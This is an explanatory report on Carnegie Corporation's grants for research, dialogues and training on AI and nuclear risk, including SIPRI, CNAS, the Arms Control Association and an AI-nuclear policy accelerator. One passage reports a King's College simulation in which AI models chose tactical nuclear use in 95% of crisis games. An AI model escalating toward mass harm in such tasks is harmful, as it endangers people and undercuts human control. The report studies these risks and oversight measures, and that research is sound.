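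The SIPRI authors' examples of useful simulations include SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, about how different weapons affect players' behavior in a conflict. It appears to be the project that Carnegie Corporation funded at Berkeley in 2017.

### SIPRI's workshops and recommendations

The 2020 study was the last publication of a two-year project that Carnegie Corporation funded. The money almost certainly came from SIPRI's grant in the 2017 competition, since the dates and purposes match.

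SIPRI held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, then one in New York that brought the regions together. The project's participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Before the final report, SIPRI published three volumes of essays, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, on Euro-Atlantic, East Asian and South Asian perspectives. Horowitz was one of the 14 contributors to the first volume.

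The workshop participants disagreed about how dangerous AI was. They discussed a modern version of the 1983 Petrov incident, in which an early-warning system using machine learning reports an attack that is not happening. Some thought officers would trust such a system too much because it usually performed better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that false alarms "actually happen all the time" and that nuclear-armed states therefore check each warning against several systems. Others doubted that an insecure or poorer state would be so careful.

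Boulanin and colleagues concluded that AI's effect depends on the balance between rivals. It is more likely to destabilize if it widens a gap in strength, and it might help if two fairly equal rivals both become more confident that they could retaliate. They found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. They also thought that states might react badly to a rival's AI plans before any system existed, for instance by building more weapons or putting existing ones on higher alert. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Petr Topychkanov, one of Boulanin's co-authors, warned against overestimating the danger, but also against "the risk of doing nothing".

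The report recommended that governments and experts develop a shared, realistic understanding of the risks, and that states publish more about their military AI, work together on problems such as AI safety, and agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces. As safeguards, it suggested testing new systems thoroughly, using more than one type of sensor with different recognition software, and having trained people verify the results.

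The authors also thought states could agree to ban fully automated nuclear command and control. To check compliance, inspectors would have to read the code, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow, so the ban might have to do without verification, like the 1972 convention on biological weapons.

The project's authors underestimated how quickly the latest advances would become military capabilities. In 2020 they thought it would take many years, "if not decades", but five years later Chernavskikh and Palayer cited AI-enabled drones in combat. The two credit a Carnegie Corporation grant without identifying it. It was probably the one SIPRI received in September 2024 to study the same subject, AI in conventional forces. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for SIPRI's next major paper on AI and nuclear weapons, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

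The 2025 paper focuses on systems that a promise of human control over nuclear launches does not cover. Satellites, bombers and command networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of a nuclear one. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people to approve each critical step toward nuclear use, training officers to challenge software, and setting up hotlines and notification arrangements. They describe the paper as a first step and call for research on particular crises.

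### Confidence-building measures

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a broader two-year project, the *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*. It included workshops and commissioned papers on subjects from military procurement to machine learning in nuclear communications. A Carnegie Corporation grant supported the project, probably separate from the foundation's 2015 award to CNAS for work on U.S.-Russian stability. Some of the commissioned papers date from about 2019, so the foundation seems to have funded AI research outside its competitions well before 2024.

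The project's main report on reducing risk was CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Paul Scharre. They considered talk of an AI arms race "overblown" because military spending on AI was still modest. They worried more that governments would cut back on testing for fear that a rival would deploy first. They pointed out that a human soldier can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when the situation has changed.

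Horowitz and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. These are usually less formal than arms control treaties and work through openness, notification and monitoring. At a CNAS event two months later (*Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021), Horowitz mentioned shared standards, "rules of the road" and an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. Under a version for AI, states might tell each other about autonomous systems they deployed, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

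The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made similar proposals in March 2021. It wanted the United States to declare that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Horowitz was pleased to see some of the CNAS ideas in its report. He and Scharre had consulted for the commission, though Horowitz said it had also drawn on its own research.

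Governments have since adopted several measures of this kind:

- In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to human control over nuclear weapons in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, according to Horowitz.
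- In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of the accounts of these steps credits the CNAS project. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, so a connection is plausible, but human control had many other supporters. The proposal most closely associated with the two authors, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, has not become policy, and Horowitz was still recommending it in 2026.

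### Two projects still under way

The Arms Control Association's new project, Firebreaks, starts from the view that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" is necessary but does not prevent every kind of accident. A person may still approve a launch based on a false warning. The partners plan to test their recommendations in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts whether the recommendations would suit other nuclear-armed states. The European Leadership Network will do most of its work in that last phase.

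The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab seems to have replaced the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment within weeks of the announcement. In late October 2025, a Berkeley researcher answered the foundation's questions alongside staff from the other two organizations (Carnegie Corporation of New York). In the same interviews, Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association said that technical fixes would address some failures but others might need human oversight, and that the responsible authorities must be able to understand and audit any solution.

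Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) lists the grant as lasting 24 months, so it should run until about the fall of 2027. The partners do not appear to have published any recommendations by early December 2026. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, spoke on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems in July 2026 and called for "immediate and decisive action" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. This work seems to be separate from Firebreaks.

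Search for Common Ground does not appear to have published results from its simulation either. Its AI agents are programs that respond to one another, and their behavior will need careful interpretation. In a recent experiment, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, AI models played out international crises, and 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that researchers can learn about language models from such games, but very little about a conflict that humans control. If a proposed measure reduces escalation among Search for Common Ground's agents, someone will still have to test it with people.

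### Is the danger exaggerated?

The King's College experiment also prompted a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. It names ten funders that have supported such work, including Carnegie Corporation, and puts their total funding for it in the millions of dollars.

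The argument is partly technical, because AI systems have no nuclear wars to learn from and an enemy might manipulate the information they receive. It is also political, because a leader who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice is very unlikely to let one choose nuclear war. Armed forces also mainly want AI for finding and hitting moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

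The commentator does think that AI makes nuclear war more likely, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. For example, AI helps hypersonic glide weapons maneuver around sensors and defenses, and could cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. SIPRI's researchers argue much the same. Boulanin and colleagues also doubted that major powers would fully automate their nuclear command, and the 2025 paper is entirely about AI outside nuclear weapon systems. The complaint therefore mostly doesn't apply to the research that Carnegie Corporation has funded. The foundation's spending is also modest. The grants in its four competitions that explicitly involve AI total $1.8 million over a decade.

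The commentator and SIPRI's researchers do disagree about advice from AI. The commentator expects leaders to trust their own judgment over a machine's. But a president who never consults an AI system may still receive a briefing from officers who did, and may not know which parts came from software. This is a practical problem because the United States is already adding AI to its nuclear command and control.

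The commentator's distinction between moving and fixed targets is less reassuring than it sounds, because a moving target can be a nuclear missile launcher. The commentator also says that American drones found and destroyed hidden Iranian missiles in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and finding some launchers is much easier than finding all of them at once. Still, a nuclear-armed state with few mobile missiles could reasonably be alarmed.

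Horowitz's article, which Carnegie Corporation partly funded, gives the skeptics considerable support. He thinks many warnings assume that armed forces will behave foolishly, when in fact they want weapons that work and that they control. He also admits there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

In his view, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. He thinks nuclear risk is highest during the early overconfidence, but too much distrust can also be dangerous if officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

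Horowitz and the AI Frontiers commentator differ most clearly on authoritarian governments. The commentator thinks dictators are especially unlikely to share power with a machine. Horowitz thinks they might prefer a machine to soldiers who could disobey, because automation would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. He also expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after an attack. If he is right, the skeptics' case is strongest for the United States and weakest for countries such as North Korea and Pakistan, which have published very little about their military plans for AI.

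## Dialogues, training and AI grants beyond nuclear policy

Carnegie Corporation also funds Track II dialogues, where specialists from rival countries can ask each other about their governments' unpublished military plans. It funds AI training for nuclear experts as well, and some of its AI-related grants do not concern nuclear weapons.

### What a Track II grant pays for

A Track II grant typically pays an organization to choose participants, bring them together and brief officials on the results. Carnegie's recent Track II grants range from about $300,000 to $600,000 and last between 18 months and three years.

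The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, run by the University of California, San Diego, received $400,000 in September 2025. About 60 academics, policy experts, and military and foreign ministry officials have met every year since 1993, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database*. They come from China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and from North Korea when it chooses to take part. Defense officials from the region hold a workshop alongside the dialogue to exchange information about their forces, doctrines and exercises.

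That was Carnegie's final grant to the San Diego dialogue, but the foundation still funds similar talks in the region. In March 2026, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy announced the renewal of a three-year, $600,000 grant for its meetings between Americans and Northeast Asians (NCAFP, 2026).

Since about 2019, the Brookings Institution and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI in national security, in a dialogue that shows how such talks might influence governments. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, not Carnegie Corporation, with funding the dialogue.

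Much of the work is slow and technical. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six terms for a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions their governments had published rather than trying to agree on a single one for each term. By then the teams had reached some shared positions, among them that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

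Presidents Biden and Xi made the same commitment that November. The dialogue may have helped prepare for it, but two of the American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, did not claim credit for the agreement when they discussed their work in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

Edelman, a former official, said that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or long studies of every issue, so they depend on outside experts for ideas. Both governments keep "total deniability" about these ideas, and officials can later adopt all or part of one, or ignore it. Hass added that several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one goes much better.

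Official talks can go badly even when unofficial ones go well. The Biden administration held one official meeting with China on AI, which Hass called "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. By July 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi had announced that official talks would resume.

Confidentiality can also keep useful ideas from spreading. Participants often follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a series of meetings to address this, where people from separate dialogues with China, Russia and India would share what they had learned about dangers such as AI. Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council would attend, along with the dialogues'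 main funders.

### The dialogues closest to AI

In September 2025 Carnegie Corporation gave the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, $300,000 for a U.S.-China dialogue on technology. Stephen Hadley, national security adviser to President George W. Bush, is to lead a group of senior and younger American experts. They will meet leading Chinese technology companies and think tanks to discuss AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and robotics.

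Carnegie Corporation of New York thinks American policymakers know too little about what is happening inside China's technology industry, according to its *Atlantic Council of the United States, Inc*. Hadley's group will therefore write recommendations and brief officials on U.S. policy toward China. The project is partly a fact-finding trip, and it can succeed even if the two sides agree on nothing.

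The SecDev Foundation in Ottawa received $400,000 at the same board meeting for its Roundtable on Military Cyber Stability. Participants from the United States, China, Russia, NATO and the European Union discuss cyber capabilities that could affect nuclear command and control or the channels governments use to communicate in a crisis. For example, a state that finds another's software in its warning network may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

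The grant pays for a continuing dialogue and an annual conference over two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant description, *SecDev Foundation*, also lists crisis-management procedures, briefings for policymakers on each side and a published assessment of new threats. It refers to emerging technologies in general and does not mention AI. An earlier grant for the roundtable, also for $400,000, went through Igarapé, a New York organization (Carnegie Corporation of New York).

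Research grants can produce similar cooperation. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examines how cyber operations could affect the two countries' nuclear command and control. Specialists from the Carnegie Endowment and China wrote it together, and Carnegie Corporation funded it, presumably through the Endowment's grant in the 2017 competition.

The foundation's $350,000 grant to the National Academy of Sciences supports a much older dialogue, with Russia. The academy set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980 to talk to Soviet scientists when the U.S. and Soviet governments were not discussing these subjects. It added dialogues with China in 1988 and India in 1998.

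The academy relies on scientists' respect for one another's work and on technical facts that both sides can check, whatever their politics. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists missile defense, space, long-range conventional weapons and cyber security among the subjects of the Russian talks, but not AI. Hadley's group is supposed to return with new information about China. The academy's dialogue also has to maintain relationships for use in a crisis, which is a reason to fund it even in years when it produces no new proposals.

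None of these three dialogues is mainly about AI. The foundation's earlier grants to the Center for a New American Security dealt with it more directly. In September 2018 the foundation approved a two-year grant for work on AI and international security, which very likely funded the think tank's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*. Another grant paid for international dialogues to draft agreements on autonomous systems, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security*. That goal fits Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's proposal for an agreement to prevent incidents between such systems.

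Other funders paid for similar work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI. The Carnegie Endowment also continued back-channel talks between Chinese and American AI experts in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *2024 Annual Report*). Carnegie Corporation gives several Endowment programs core support that could help pay for such talks, but its board approved no grant specifically for them at meetings between June 2025 and June 2026.

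### The AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator

In December 2025 the foundation gave the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, $400,000 over 24 months for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator. The program is meant to teach 25–30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year how AI works and what it could mean for nuclear policy. If it trains two groups of this size, the grant will come to about $7,000 to $8,000 per person.

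The foundation had already funded the institute's work on this subject. In June 2021, it gave the institute a 14-month grant to bring together national security policymakers and Silicon Valley technologists to study command and control, cyber vulnerabilities and the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*.

Applications for the first group opened on 10 February 2026. Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) asked for people who typically had at least seven to ten years' experience and were in a position to influence policy soon. Participants keep their jobs while they take part, from March to December 2026. The program has three main parts:

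- A five-day bootcamp in the San Francisco Bay Area, where participants meet AI developers and see how they build and test their systems.
- Monthly online seminars on particular links between AI and nuclear policy.
- "Policy labs", in which small groups develop tools or proposals that officials could use.

The exercises cover early warning, escalation, verification and communication in a crisis. Sahil Shah, who leads the program, thinks people often discuss AI and nuclear weapons without knowing enough about how AI systems behave in practice. He wants participants to judge the technology after using it and talking to the people who build it.

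More than 100 people applied, and on 9 April the institute announced a first group of 26 people of six nationalities. The institute gave preference to applicants from the United States and its allies and partners, so the program does not bring rivals together as a Track II dialogue does.

The list of participants in Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) can be grouped by employer:

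| Employer | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| U.S. government departments and armed forces | 14 |
| U.S. nuclear laboratories and sites, and the Institute for Defense Analyses | 6 |
| Nonprofits, philanthropy and universities | 4 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |

Four of the government participants work for the Joint Staff at the Pentagon. The group's members have jobs such as evaluating missile crews, managing secure communication lines between the United States and other countries, and developing ways to verify future arms agreements. One participant works for Longview Philanthropy, which funds nuclear projects alongside Carnegie Corporation.

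This group differs somewhat from the one in the foundation's grant description. The foundation was worried that most nuclear experts "in civil society and academia" did not understand AI well enough, and expected participants to develop research projects with mentors' help. The institute told applicants the program was not a research fellowship, and chose mostly people who work for the American government or for laboratories and research centers that support it.

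There is a good case for this choice, since an officer who has seen an AI model fail may be more likely to question its advice in a crisis, and officials can use what they learn immediately. But officers and officials are less free than academics to criticize their employers in public. If future groups have the same makeup, the program will add few independent experts who can check what governments say about AI in nuclear systems.

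The foundation also supports more traditional training. In June 2025 it gave the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, in Rome, $250,000 for two courses on new technologies and strategic stability (Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025)). Each course lasts about a week and is mainly for people new to nuclear security.

### Bridging the Gap

Academics who study international relations usually receive little training in making their work useful to governments. Universities also tend to hire and promote them for academic publications, which gives them little reason to write for anyone else. Bridging the Gap, a project now based at the University of Denver, teaches scholars to do policy-relevant research and present it to officials and the public. It also works with university leaders to remove obstacles to such work.

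The foundation calls it a flagship project and gave it a final two-year grant of $1 million in September 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2023) had earlier described its efforts to build a network of scholars who could influence foreign policy decisions.

The foundation's description of its $1 million grant for Bridging the Gap does not mention AI. The project could help AI researchers reach policymakers, but it teaches skills that scholars could use on almost any subject, so the grant should not count as AI funding.

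A smaller grant for similar purposes does include AI. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, received a final $500,000 at the same meeting. It will hold six expert workshops over two years on subjects such as AI, nuclear risk and competition between great powers, and follow each with policy briefs and essays. The center will also host six experienced practitioners as visiting fellows.

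### AI in research, education and migration

The foundation's other AI-related grants mostly fund projects that use the technology or teach people about it. One of the largest, $1 million in September 2025, went to the Council on Foreign Relations for the Open Source Observatory, an online library it is building for people who study China but do not read Chinese. The council plans to make millions of pages of government documents and academic texts available, translate them with a language model trained for the project, and provide tools for searching and analyzing them.

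The project has processed ten thousand previously unavailable Chinese government texts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Named One of Fast Company’s Most Innovative Companies of 2026*. The library could help researchers study Chinese military AI, among many other subjects. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Council on Foreign Relations, Inc* gives a more general reason for the grant: American analysts are at a disadvantage because far more Chinese people read English than Americans read Chinese.

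Carnegie made two grants that September for AI in African higher education. The African Technology Policy Studies Network in Nairobi received $900,000 over three years to strengthen African universities' capacity in AI. Michigan State University received $895,000 for a partnership with African universities that includes a doctoral program in AI (Carnegie Corporation of New York).

The foundation's National Program, which works on education and democracy in the United States, treats AI partly as a misinformation problem. The Digital Inquiry Group, a California nonprofit, received $400,000 to add AI to its digital literacy lessons for several school subjects. In June 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, received $750,000 for weekly videos and lessons and a teacher certificate course on media literacy and AI (Andrew Carnegie Foundation (2026)). The R Street Institute,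 a center-right think tank, has a $400,000 grant for work that includes studying AI's role in elections (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database*).

Two of the migration grants that the foundation announced in July 2026 fund AI projects to protect civilians. Northwestern University received $1.2 million to build a platform that maps safe routes for people fleeing armed groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. The Danish Refugee Council received $1.75 million to use machine learning to predict where conflict will drive people from their homes in Nigeria and Colombia (Crooks). But an armed group with access to the map of safe routes could use it to find the people fleeing, and a wrong forecast could send aid to the wrong place.

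From June 2025 to June 2026, the foundation's board approved 305 grants worth $236 million at five quarterly meetings. The table groups the AI-related grants from those meetings by the role AI plays in them. It includes the Arms Control Association's research on AI in nuclear operations and Search for Common Ground's simulation of a nuclear crisis.

| Role of AI | Recipients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
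| A tool for other work | Council on Foreign Relations, Danish Refugee Council, Northwestern University, Search for Common Ground | $4.4 million |
| A subject for schools and universities to teach or develop | African Technology Policy Studies Network, Digital Inquiry Group, Michigan State University, Poynter Institute | $2.9 million |
| One subject among several in policy research or dialogue | Atlantic Council, Perry World House, R Street Institute | $1.2 million |
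| A source of nuclear danger | Arms Control Association, Institute for Security and Technology | $0.9 million |

These grants total about $9.4 million, or 4% of the money the board approved. The foundation committed nearly five times as much to projects that use AI as to projects specifically about the nuclear dangers of AI.

The first figure is a rough estimate. It overcounts by including the full value of grants only partly about AI, such as those to the R Street Institute and Michigan State, but it omits the four general grants on emerging technologies from the 2025 competition. Adding all $2 million from those four grants would bring the amount for AI's nuclear dangers to $2.9 million, still well below the $4.4 million for AI as a tool.

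Some smaller grants are also missing, since the board's published lists seem to leave them out. In September 2025, for instance, the foundation renewed its support for a *New York Times* opinion series on nuclear weapons, but the grant is not among the 94 on that month's list. The newspaper's editorial board planned to cover the link between AI and nuclear weapons.
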